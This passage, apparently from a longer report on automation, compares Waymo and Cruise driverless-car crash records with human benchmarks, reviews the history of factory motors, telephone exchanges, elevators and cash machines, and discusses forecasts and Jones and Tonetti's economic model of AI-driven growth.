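| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

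The reduction was greatest for errors that a distracted driver makes, such as running into the car ahead. Waymo's cars can do less about other people's mistakes, so they had a smaller advantage in crashes where they were hit from behind. Three crashes with cyclists are too few to support a conclusion.

A comparison of crash types needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of types in 576 driverless crashes from federal reports with that in a national sample of human crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in Levy and Murnane's left turn, was only 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This doesn't prove that the cars are especially good at such turns, because they may take routes that avoid difficult ones, and sometimes the other driver was turning. Classification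 errors could also contribute, because a language model sorted the reports into types and the federal data offer no direct check on how well it recognised these turns. Jang calculates that it would have had to miss more than half of them to explain the difference.

Automated cars were also far more likely to be standing still when a crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. For rear-end crashes, the evidence so far doesn't support the suspicion that automated cars stop so abruptly that people run into them. Jang found that automated cars were no more likely than others to be stationary in these crashes, and in the IIHS data, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often per mile than they hit one another.

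### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, while a human driver's bad habits stay with that driver. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup was facing an unusual way. Two human drivers could have made the same mistake, but the shared software made a repeat much more likely.

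In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the school year began. Nobody was hurt. That December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles by sending them an update, but the district kept reporting violations afterwards. As with other learned systems, developers could not simply find the faulty rule and replace it.

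On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, a car first sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that a queue formed, and the waiting cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

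Each car was working as designed, but this was a common-mode failure because they all relied on the same remote staff, and Waymo had not planned for so many requests at once. The city's working traffic lights, which Waymo did not own, had also been part of the environmental control.

The most damaging case for a company involved a single car. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but the software, like MCAS, had misidentified the situation.

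Cruise did not make the dragging clear to regulators at first, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. In 2018, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues write that the Cruise and Uber crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

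### The human benchmark

A fair comparison is difficult because companies had to report almost any contact by a driverless car, while people don't report many of their crashes. The IIHS researchers read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They decided that a police report was at least possible for 22% of 736 crashes. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

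Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on very few crashes. The study is a preprint, and it relies on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. This is close to the IIHS figure of 81%, but the two comparisons use quite different benchmarks. Waymo assumes that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27.

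Much of the difference between the Waymo and IIHS results comes from how they treat location and unreported crashes. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which can be busier than the rest of the city. It also adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. IIHS uses the whole urban area and adds no allowance, but it leaves out Waymo's minor crashes. Removing Waymo's allowance would lower its overall benchmark to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. The exact percentage depends on debatable choices, but Waymo's cars do much better than people under either method.

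Waymo's researchers have also published a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). They divided crashes into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase in any of them.

Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. On this view, much of Waymo's advantage could come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars have. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this objection. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent cars with modern driver assistance. The comparison still includes careless drivers, so it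 doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those with automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the cars drive better, and empty cars add traffic. Hubbard reports that 48% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

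The comparisons have gaps. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that almost no snow falls in the cities Waymo analysed and that the company can't adjust for the time of day. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that totals like these can hide unusual failures and traffic jams. The San Francisco power cut is a good example, because hundreds of streets can be blocked without adding a crash to the statistics.

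### Why the record on deaths is thin

IIHS found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore weak evidence that the cars were less deadly.

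By June 2026, the same rate would have produced about six fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars had been involved in at least two. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in the Phoenix area ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's cars don't seem to have caused either death, but both crashes count here because the human benchmark also includes every vehicle involved, whoever was to blame.

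If there were no other fatal crashes, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a record this good about 6% of the time. A third fatal crash would raise that to 15%. The calculation is rough because it uses a rate from earlier years and a different mix of cities. It suggests, but doesn't establish, that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Serious injuries are better evidence because they are more common. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark predicts, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes where 58 were expected. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is probably at least 85%, even allowing for chance in such a small count.

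### What carries over to office work

A company that replaces staff with agents could similarly see fewer errors overall but more that happen together. It would need to know whether its human reviewers could cope if every agent needed help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

Agents may also go through a long delay between a good demonstration and a service without supervision. Thirteen years passed between the mock city race of 2007 and Waymo's public driverless rides. Similar delays are most likely where agents have to learn from real work and mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine. Much office and software work doesn't have this limit. An agent can practise programming in a sandbox, where a failed attempt does almost no harm, so the slow progress of driverless cars is a poor guide to how quickly such agents will improve.

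Driving is also easier to judge than legal work. A good journey involves some difficult trade-offs, but a crash is easy to identify. A bad legal brief may go unnoticed for years, and few law firms know how often their lawyers make mistakes, so most lack the human benchmark that made the driving studies possible.

The federal road safety agency collects crash reports and oversees recalls, and a state can take a company's cars off the road, as California did with Cruise. Most office work has no such regulator. If an AI agent gives 500 clients the same bad tax advice, the clients may never find out that others have the same problem.

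The most important difference may be how fast a system can spread. Waymo has to buy, equip, charge and clean every car, and it expands its service one area at a time. When its software was failing to stop for school buses, the company had only a few thousand cars on the road. The developer of an office agent can release a new version to millions of users in a day, before anyone has time to find a similar fault.

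## How earlier automation spread and how well it was predicted

People can take decades to adopt a machine that already works. Electric motors, dial telephones, automatic elevators and cash machines all spread slowly. Errors and safety fears delayed some of them, but the cost of new equipment and the work of reorganising around it usually mattered more.

### Electric motors in factories

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for driving machines in American factories (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). An engine turned steel shafts that ran the length of each floor below the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

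Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

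The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. According to David (1990), electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power in 1899. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. This change came some 40 years after Edison began selling electric power.

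David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to replace profitably. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914. Motors only partly explain the surge in the 1920s. Industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity.

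Damron's own data come from individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, whose owners had more invested in their existing equipment. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch. Checking that the machines worked was hardly an obstacle to adoption, since anyone could see whether a loom was running.

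### Telephone exchanges

In early telephone networks, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, converted its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why this took nearly 90 years.

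Errors were part of the reason automatic telephone switching spread slowly at first. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Machines did not match operators on speed and accuracy until around 1917. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and dial service reached 32% of the Bell network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

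The rest of the business also had to change. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. Companies had designed their telephones, directories, prices and buildings for a system with operators. Telephone numbers were also a problem, because in large cities they consisted of an exchange name followed by four digits. Engineers printed letters on the dial so that callers could dial the start of the name.

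Feigenbaum and Gross built a model in which switching is part of every other activity, and costs are lower when connected tasks use the same method. Suppose an activity costs $1 before any savings. Using a machine saves 15 cents on switching and 15 cents on the activity's own task. Using the same method for both tasks, whether people or machines do them, saves 20 cents. If people do both tasks, the activity costs 80 cents. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 85 cents, because the methods no longer match. Automating both lowers it to 50 cents, but the company has to buy machines for every activity.

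Local market size explains much of the remaining delay. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so operators' work became much harder as cities grew. Small exchanges didn't have this problem and gained little from automation. Yet Bell managers had earlier used automatic equipment in small markets as a stopgap until there was enough business to justify hiring an operator, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

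AT&T's engineers expected machines to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the number of operators fell by nearly half in cities of up to 100,000 people, a smaller drop than expected because the companies still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls. Nationally, historical tables from the Census Bureau give about 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940 and 420,000 in 1970. The growth after 1940 probably happened because people made far more calls and many offices had their own switchboards.

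These totals don't show what happened to the women who lost their jobs. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work expanded. But women who were operators when their exchange was automated were more likely to be in lower-paid work, or no longer working, ten years later.

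### Elevators

A popular explanation for the slow spread of automatic elevators is that passengers feared them. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, reports that the elevators existed by 1900, but passengers would step in, see no operator and walk out. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. The industry reassured people with a recorded voice, a red stop button and advertisements showing children and grandmothers. Automatic elevators became common after 1950.

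This account leaves out the limits of early operatorless elevators, which suited private houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves, and the elevator answered one call at a time. It could stop level with the floor only if it moved slowly. In the mid-1920s the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that picked up everyone travelling in the same direction, but the version without an operator still had hand-operated doors.

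Gray also reports that some busy buildings in this period had elevators that an operator ran during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran themselves at quieter times. This counts against fear as the main cause. The owners were willing to let people ride alone, but they needed operators at those hours because the automatic system couldn't handle a crowd.

Elevators that could serve a busy office building without operators arrived around 1950. The Health Care Blog quotes an elevator engineer who dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator, in a Dallas office building, to 1950, so he probably did not count the simpler machines of 1900. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its new control system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The system sent more cars up in the morning and down in the evening, and cost 2.5%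 more to install than elevators with operators.

After that, wages gave owners a strong reason to switch. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That works out to a saving of about $6,000 a year per job.

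Safety fears seem to have shaped the design of automatic elevators more than they delayed their adoption. In 1953, a Chicago union leader argued that operators prevented robberies and assaults, according to a newspaper cutting collected by Pessimists Archive. Fear of automatic elevators is also hard to separate from real engineering problems, because a powered door that might close on a passenger was a good reason for caution.

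### Cash machines

Automation has eliminated only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, that of elevator operator, according to research by the economist James Bessen described in Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. Bessen's best-known example of an occupation that survived automation is the bank teller.

Barclays opened the first cash machine in London in 1967, and American banks followed two years later. The machines had to count notes exactly and identify the customer, but banks could limit the damage from errors. The first Barclays machine paid out £10 at a time, and staff could compare the cash left in it with the records. The bigger obstacles were that early machines were expensive and that they served only the owning bank's customers until banks linked them into shared networks in the 1980s. The United States had about 100,000 machines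 in 1990 and 400,000 in 2010.

Bessen found that the average urban bank branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. The number of urban branches rose by 43% because branches had become cheaper to run and states had relaxed their limits on opening them. The total number of tellers in urban branches therefore fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The country had roughly 500,000 tellers in 1980 and slightly more in 2010.

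The number of tellers later fell to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks, whereas mobile banking removed much of the reason to visit a branch. People often leave out this decline when they cite tellers as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs.

With elevators, telephones and cash machines, customers took over the open-ended part of the job. An elevator operator could help someone who asked for the dentist, and a telephone operator could help a caller who knew only a name. The machines needed a floor, a number or a menu choice. AT&T had to use newspapers, radio and cinema announcements to teach the public to dial, and some customers resented having to dial for themselves.

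### The record of the routine-task hypothesis

The 2003 claim that computers replace routine work and complement nonroutine work was successful for years. It explained why clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale shrank in the United States and Europe from the 1980s on, while employment grew in well-paid professions and low-paid services. An older theory, that computers favour educated workers, could not explain the growth in low-paid services.

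Susskind distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that machines are better at routine tasks than at nonroutine ones, from a strong version, that they can't do nonroutine tasks at all. Most of the economic models that built on the 2003 paper assumed the strong version, but the paper itself said only that the limit applied "at present".

The strong version of the claim, that machines could not do certain tasks, repeatedly proved wrong. In 2013 economists listed taking restaurant orders among the tasks machines could not do, and later that year two American chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as an example of a hard task, and an app that did it came out the same year. By 2017 a program trained on 129,450 images could judge whether a patch of skin was cancerous about as accurately as dermatologists.

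The restaurant example is weaker than the others, because a tablet doesn't understand a spoken order. Customers enter the order themselves, much as callers did with the telephone dial. Susskind also looked specifically for failures of the hypothesis, so his list can't show how often it was wrong. The hypothesis's prediction that computers would have little effect on janitors has held up fairly well.

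Language models and agents have further weakened the claim that computers only assist with nonroutine work. Software now drafts entire legal briefs, and the best agents complete a substantial share of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. A weaker claim may still be true, that computers are less reliable at nonroutine work than at routine work, since payroll software makes far fewer mistakes than an agent that redesigns a bathroom.

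### Two estimates of jobs at risk

In *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine job characteristics, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score the risk of automation for 702 occupations. They counted every job in an occupation that scored above 70% as high-risk.

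Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that only 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation. They started with Frey and Osborne's scores but used a survey of what individual workers did. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

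The cutoff at 70% makes this difference look larger than it is. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 75%, so all 100 count as high-risk. A survey of those workers might lead to scores of 90% for 30 of them and 69% for the other 70. The average would still be about 75%, but the number at high risk would fall from 100 to 30. A later OECD study, with more countries and more detailed data, put the high-risk share at 14%.

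Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do, not how many jobs would disappear, so the growth of American payrolls by over 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2024 does not refute their 47% figure. Their ranking of occupations is easier to judge. They gave bank tellers a score of 98%, and teller jobs have since declined. But they gave writers 3.8%, software developers 4.2% and graphic designers 8.2%, and these occupations do much of the work at which AI has improved fastest. The OECD figure has the same weakness because it started from the same scores.

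### The radiologist forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that machines would interpret medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, when radiologists' average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark. By then, regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

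He was partly right about the task. Some programs matched specialists at finding a particular disease in a particular kind of scan, but a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Interpreting images also took only about 36% of radiologists' time in a study of three hospitals in Vancouver, and much of the rest went on supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, because results come back sooner.

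Verification slowed the adoption of radiology software more than it slowed the adoption of motors or telephones. Patients and scanners differ between hospitals, so a program that works well at one may do worse at another, as Epic's sepsis predictor did. The radiologist is usually still responsible for the diagnosis and reads the scan anyway, so the hospital saves little labour.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

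| Forecast | Which tasks | How fast | What happened to the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearings, 1940: telephone service fully mechanised in a few years | Right | Much too fast, as it took 38 years | Operators roughly doubled by 1970 |
| New York union, 1963: no elevator operators within a decade | Right | Somewhat too fast | Right, since hardly any remained by 2015 |
| Routine-task hypothesis, 2003 | Right about routine work, wrong about much nonroutine work | No date | Right about the decline of routine jobs |
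| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Underrated writing, design and programming | Their two decades end in 2033 | No forecast |
| Hinton, 2016 | Right about some narrow tasks | Too fast | Wrong |

Engineers and companies mostly expected change too soon, as they did with driverless cars. They had seen a machine do the central task and paid less attention to everything around it. Economists who reasoned from the limits of programming instead underestimated what machines would learn to do.

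The elevator forecast was accurate partly because it came late, when most of New York's operators were already gone. The job was also unusually simple, so little was left for an operator to do once the elevator could stop level with the floor, open its doors and handle calls by itself. Forecasters have had more trouble with jobs that combine many tasks, because employment then depends on how much demand for the service grows when its price falls.

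### Why these cases are a biased sample

Historians write mostly about machines that succeeded. In the 1980s General Motors spent billions of dollars on factory automation, and the robots at one plant reportedly painted each other instead of the cars. Histories that leave out such failures make automation look more inevitable than it was.

The four cases may also exaggerate how slow automation is, because quick successes attract less curiosity. David studied motors to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because its delay was puzzling. Feigenbaum and Gross also mention two quicker cases. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions because they could plant it without changing much else, and automatic washing machines replaced a self-contained task.

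The length of a delay also depends on when the count starts. Dial service took 51 years to reach 60% of the Bell network if we count from Strowger's invention, but only 23 from 1917, when machines first matched operators. Automatic elevators took half a century to catch on after the first push-button models, but New York lost most of its elevator operators within 13 years of the first operatorless office elevator.

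The four technologies also differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate any one cause by comparing them. AT&T was a regulated monopoly that made its own equipment, while thousands of separate owners decided whether to automate their elevators. Banks had to teach the public to use their new machines, but factory owners did not. Comparisons within one technology are more informative. Damron followed 714 cotton mills that could all buy the same kind of motor, so differences in their finances, old equipment and distance from a power plant are more likely to explain why some switched before others.

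## Whether the past course of automation predicts this one

If AI spreads as electric motors and dial telephones did, it will take decades to change most work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect roughly this. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology". They don't mean that its effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that it will change the economy at about the pace of earlier technologies. Their reasoning about the pace comes down to four claims:

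1. AI is a further case of automation.
2. Its economic effect depends on which products companies build with it and how widely people use them, more than on what the best models can do.
3. Costly errors slow down both the building and the use of these products.
4. Large effects will therefore take decades.

### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. A sudden jump in invention can leave the other three almost unchanged.

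Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on errors includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what a particular person will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most use simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none uses a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to foresee how a complicated model will go wrong, as happened with Epic's sepsis predictor. Another reason may be that a complicated model often predicts no better than a simple one when it has only a few dozen facts about each person.

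Where errors do little harm, they expect habits and organisations to determine how fast automation proceeds. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of what a company knows is also unwritten, so each company has to learn for itself how to use AI. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies will limit how much these can be sped up.

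This argument can hold even if AI models improve quickly, so an impressive new model is not evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow change as the median outcome and give no probabilities. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes very fast progress. Both sides agreed that if companies soon built and deployed an AI system as capable as people at nearly everything, it would not be a normal technology, so their dispute is partly about whether such a system is coming.

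### An economy of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a mathematical model of the idea that essential tasks hold back total output. Written for a list of separate tasks, their formula for output is

Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₁ is how much of the first task gets done, α₁ is its importance, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Within a single task, machines can fully replace people, and a company automates the task once a machine does it more cheaply.

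Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one unit of each, and an elasticity of 0.5. The formula then becomes 10 divided by the sum of 1/Y₁, 1/Y₂ and so on, so output is 1. If AI makes one task unlimited, its term in the sum drops to zero and output rises to 10/9, a gain of 11%. If AI makes five tasks unlimited, output doubles. The table shows output for three elasticities, with the amounts of the other tasks held fixed.

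| Tasks made unlimited | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 of 10 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 in their main results. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between machines and labour as a whole at 0.3 to 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. Computers illustrate the effect of a low elasticity. Companies have far more computing power than in 2000, yet information technology's share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI in cognitive work that earns a third of GDP would raise output by less than a fifth.

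### What the model finds in the past

In this model, a company gains nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Machines earned about 35% of income, so their faster improvement added about 1.3 points (0.35 × 3.6) to annual productivity growth. All other sources together subtracted about 0.1 points, leaving roughly the 1.2% annual growth in the official statistics.

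They then calculate what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of them, but the machines had kept improving. The automated tasks would have become steadily cheaper, but the remaining two-thirds would have limited output. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. On this account, past growth came mainly from automating new tasks, so a technology that sped up that process could matter a great deal.

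### What it projects

Jones and Tonetti ran two main simulations of the future. If automation continues as it has in private business generally, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the equations must stop holding before then, but nothing in them slows the acceleration of growth.

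The slow simulation is close to the tipping point at which growth explodes. Automation raises output, which pays for research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with Φ. In their baseline, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. In a simplified version of their formula, the tipping point comes when companies automate about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the slow simulation starts at 1.7%.

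Past data can't show which side of such a fine line the economy is on, and the next few decades may not either. In the slow simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether companies eventually automate every task or can never automate the last 3%.

### How the automated share was measured

To estimate how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. They had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far companies had automated each task in different years. For private business, the average estimate rose from 33% for 1950 to 81% for 2023. They had considered hiring research assistants, but the job would have been huge and it would have been difficult to keep the assistants' judgements consistent.

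The results depend heavily on these estimates. If the true automation rate was half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves little support for the 87% figure. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its random error, but repetition won't remove a bias that every run shares. A language model has learned about automation from written accounts, which favour the successes.

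Their figures have also changed between drafts. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave machines an advantage of at least 5 points, while the March draft gives at least 3 across all the industries studied. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation. In Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13% in the fast simulation, up from 9.6% in the March draft, and 2.6% in the slow one, up from 2.5%. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) as a working paper on 23 November, so the March figures may already be out of date.

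### Tasks that go back to people

Some companies have handed automated tasks back to people, which never happens in the model. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, though the assistant still handled most of the chats.

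Such reversals predate AI. Bell, for example, used automatic exchanges in small towns as a stopgap. Powell, in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble*, claims that companies are now turning from AI back to labour because labour is cheaper. Those reversals would be about price, whereas Klarna's was mainly about quality. A few cases and one opinion essay are too little evidence to establish how common either kind is.

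The assumption probably does little harm to the historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti compare the automated share about once a decade, so a task that a company automates and hands back to people within two years hardly affects the results. The assumption matters more for anyone tracking AI's progress through company announcements. Klarna's 2024 announcement described customer service as one task, but the company later found that some of the work suited its AI assistant and some suited people.

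### Errors in the model

The production function has no separate term for errors, but ordinary mistakes could still enter it as higher costs. In the earlier example of a $2 machine, checks and repairs raised the cost of each task to $14, not counting errors that got through. In the model, the machine would be less productive, and companies would automate the task later.

Sudden failures fit the past pattern of automation less easily. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a result from Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1% of GDP. Output rises by less than 1% if these tasks become ten times more productive, but immediately falls by 68% if they become ten times less productive.

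The size of this fall depends strongly on the elasticity. The formula above gives a fall of 68% with an elasticity of 0.2, which is the value in a later draft, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. The fall would be 39% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 8% with 0.5.

These calculations also assume that nobody moves to help with the failed tasks. If workers and equipment could move freely, the share on these tasks would rise from 1% to about 6%, and output would fall by about 6% instead of 68%. Most of the damage therefore depends on whether people can still step in. Neely describes a November 2026 failure of the system that calculates the weight and balance of each aircraft at Delta. Crews used manual workarounds, and more than 1,000 flights were delayed. If nobody had known the manual method, Delta would have had to wait for the repair.

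### Is AI just more automation?

Earlier machines replaced physical work and a few narrow kinds of mental work, which made human intelligence more valuable. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of a journal essay, accepts that a technology able to do any cognitive task could be different. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. (The translation discloses that Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and that Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay.)

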